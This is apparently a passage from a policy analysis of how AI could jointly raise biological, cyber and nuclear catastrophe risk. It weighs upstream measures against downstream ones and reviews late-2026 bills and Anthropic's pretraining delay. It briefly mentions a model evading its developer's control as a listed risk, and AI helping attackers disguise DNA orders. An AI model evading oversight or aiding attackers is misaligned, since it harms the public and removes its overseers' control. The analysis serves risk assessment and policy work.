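Downstream measures also protect against errors in the causal model. If rivalry between great powers explains the whole link between hazardous AI and the catastrophes, containing AI achieves nothing, but better disease surveillance works as well as before. The upstream measure's expected reduction is therefore 1.66 points multiplied by the probability that AI is the cause. This stays above the biological measure's 0.89 points until an analyst puts the chance that AI is only a symptom of rivalry above about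 46%, so acting on AI remains the better choice even with considerable doubt.

Downstream measures may, however, work less well when AI is hazardous, because an AI system might help an attacker to disguise a DNA order or to exploit software flaws faster than operators can patch them. Suppose patching halves cyber risk when AI is contained but cuts it by only a quarter when AI is hazardous. Patching then lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by 1.33 percentage points, less than the upstream measure's 1.66. An analyst should therefore estimate a downstream measure's effect separately in each AI state before comparing it with an upstream measure.

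Acting on AI may also prevent disasters that nobody has listed, an advantage that is hard to show in a table. Screening DNA orders, by contrast, can only help with dangers that involve DNA.

### What AI could have prevented

Some upstream measures also remove protection. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that AI put to good use will probably be one of the strongest defences against misused or badly built AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the industry to slow down.

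Suppose, in the two-state example, that pacing halves the chance of hazardous AI but also delays vaccines, patches and better warning systems, raising all three risks by the same percentage in both states. If the increase were about 14%, pacing would do no better than the biological measure. At about 31%, it would have no net benefit.

Upstream measures differ in how much protection they remove. Securing a model's weights against theft takes nothing from the developer's legitimate users. Access limits may block a vaccine researcher along with an attacker, although a developer can make exceptions for people it has vetted. Pacing delays useful and dangerous capabilities together, so its benefit depends on what people do with the extra time. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues for pacing on the grounds that risk prevention needs time to keep up with capabilities.

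This favours starting with the upstream measures that have few side effects. Pacing AI development needs a stronger argument, either that the present speed makes hazardous AI much more likely or that defenders will use the extra time better than attackers.

### Policy in late 2026

Almost all the prominent proposals of late 2026 act upstream. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that included alignment, and that the delay does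 not affect models already on sale.

The six-week delay combines two upstream measures, pacing AI development and securing model weights, which an analyst should assess separately. It probably achieves little as pacing, because six weeks is only about 1% of a decade and the delay doesn't bind any other developer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) does quote Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", on the grounds that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The security gains could matter far more than the lost weeks if Anthropic's weights are much harder to steal by January.

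The proposals in Congress would bind every large developer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Policy | Status in early December 2026 | Main upstream measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own actions | Voluntary | Weight security, access limits, a short delay |
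| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing inside companies, power to block release, limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Independent evaluation, power to block, no binding federal safety standards |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | California's in force, the others from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports |

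The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that directly provides for pacing. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, describes the bill as a floor that states may build on. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the state laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Those duties make it easier to find out what a developer is doing, but they lower the risk only if somebody acts on the information.

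Downstream policy has drawn less attention. The clearest example of it from the same weeks is the NSA's call for an immediate upgrade to cryptography, which would protect systems regardless of who attacks them. The United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them communicate in a crisis if an AI system caused a military alarm. However, neither the hotline nor the main provisions of the three bills limit how armed forces use AI in nuclear warning.

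### Does any policy require a joint assessment?

None of these laws and bills appears to require developers to assess biological, cyber and nuclear risks together. Jackson and colleagues note that California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit all recommend assessing large-scale risks but leave the method largely undefined. A developer can therefore satisfy them by analysing each risk separately. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act would have set national standards for "assessments of catastrophic risk", but this is not a requirement for a combined figure. The main provisions of the revised bill and its two rivals don't require one either.

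Anthropic's draft bill also treats the dangers separately. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A nuclear war that began because leaders trusted an AI system's bad advice doesn't obviously fit any of these.

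Testing each risk separately can miss a common cause even when each test is sound. Suppose a regulator blocked any model that added more than 2.5 percentage points to any single catastrophic risk over a decade. A model responsible for all of AI's effect in the two-state example would add 1.0, 2.0 and 0.6 points to the three risks. It would pass every test while adding 3.6 points in total, nearly as much as the total cyber risk.

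Touzet and colleagues propose something closer to a joint assessment. Regulators would require developers to account for dependence when modelling risk scenarios. Independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with preset limits. But the estimates are still so uncertain that a developer could choose assumptions to stay under almost any limit.

A more modest requirement would avoid some of that. Developers could estimate all three risks over the same decade and for the same AI states, and report which safeguards they had relied on in more than one estimate. A regulator could then add up AI's contribution across the three and compare this rough total with each separate risk. California might be able to encourage this in how it implements SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the state's choices will affect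 how other governments regulate AI.
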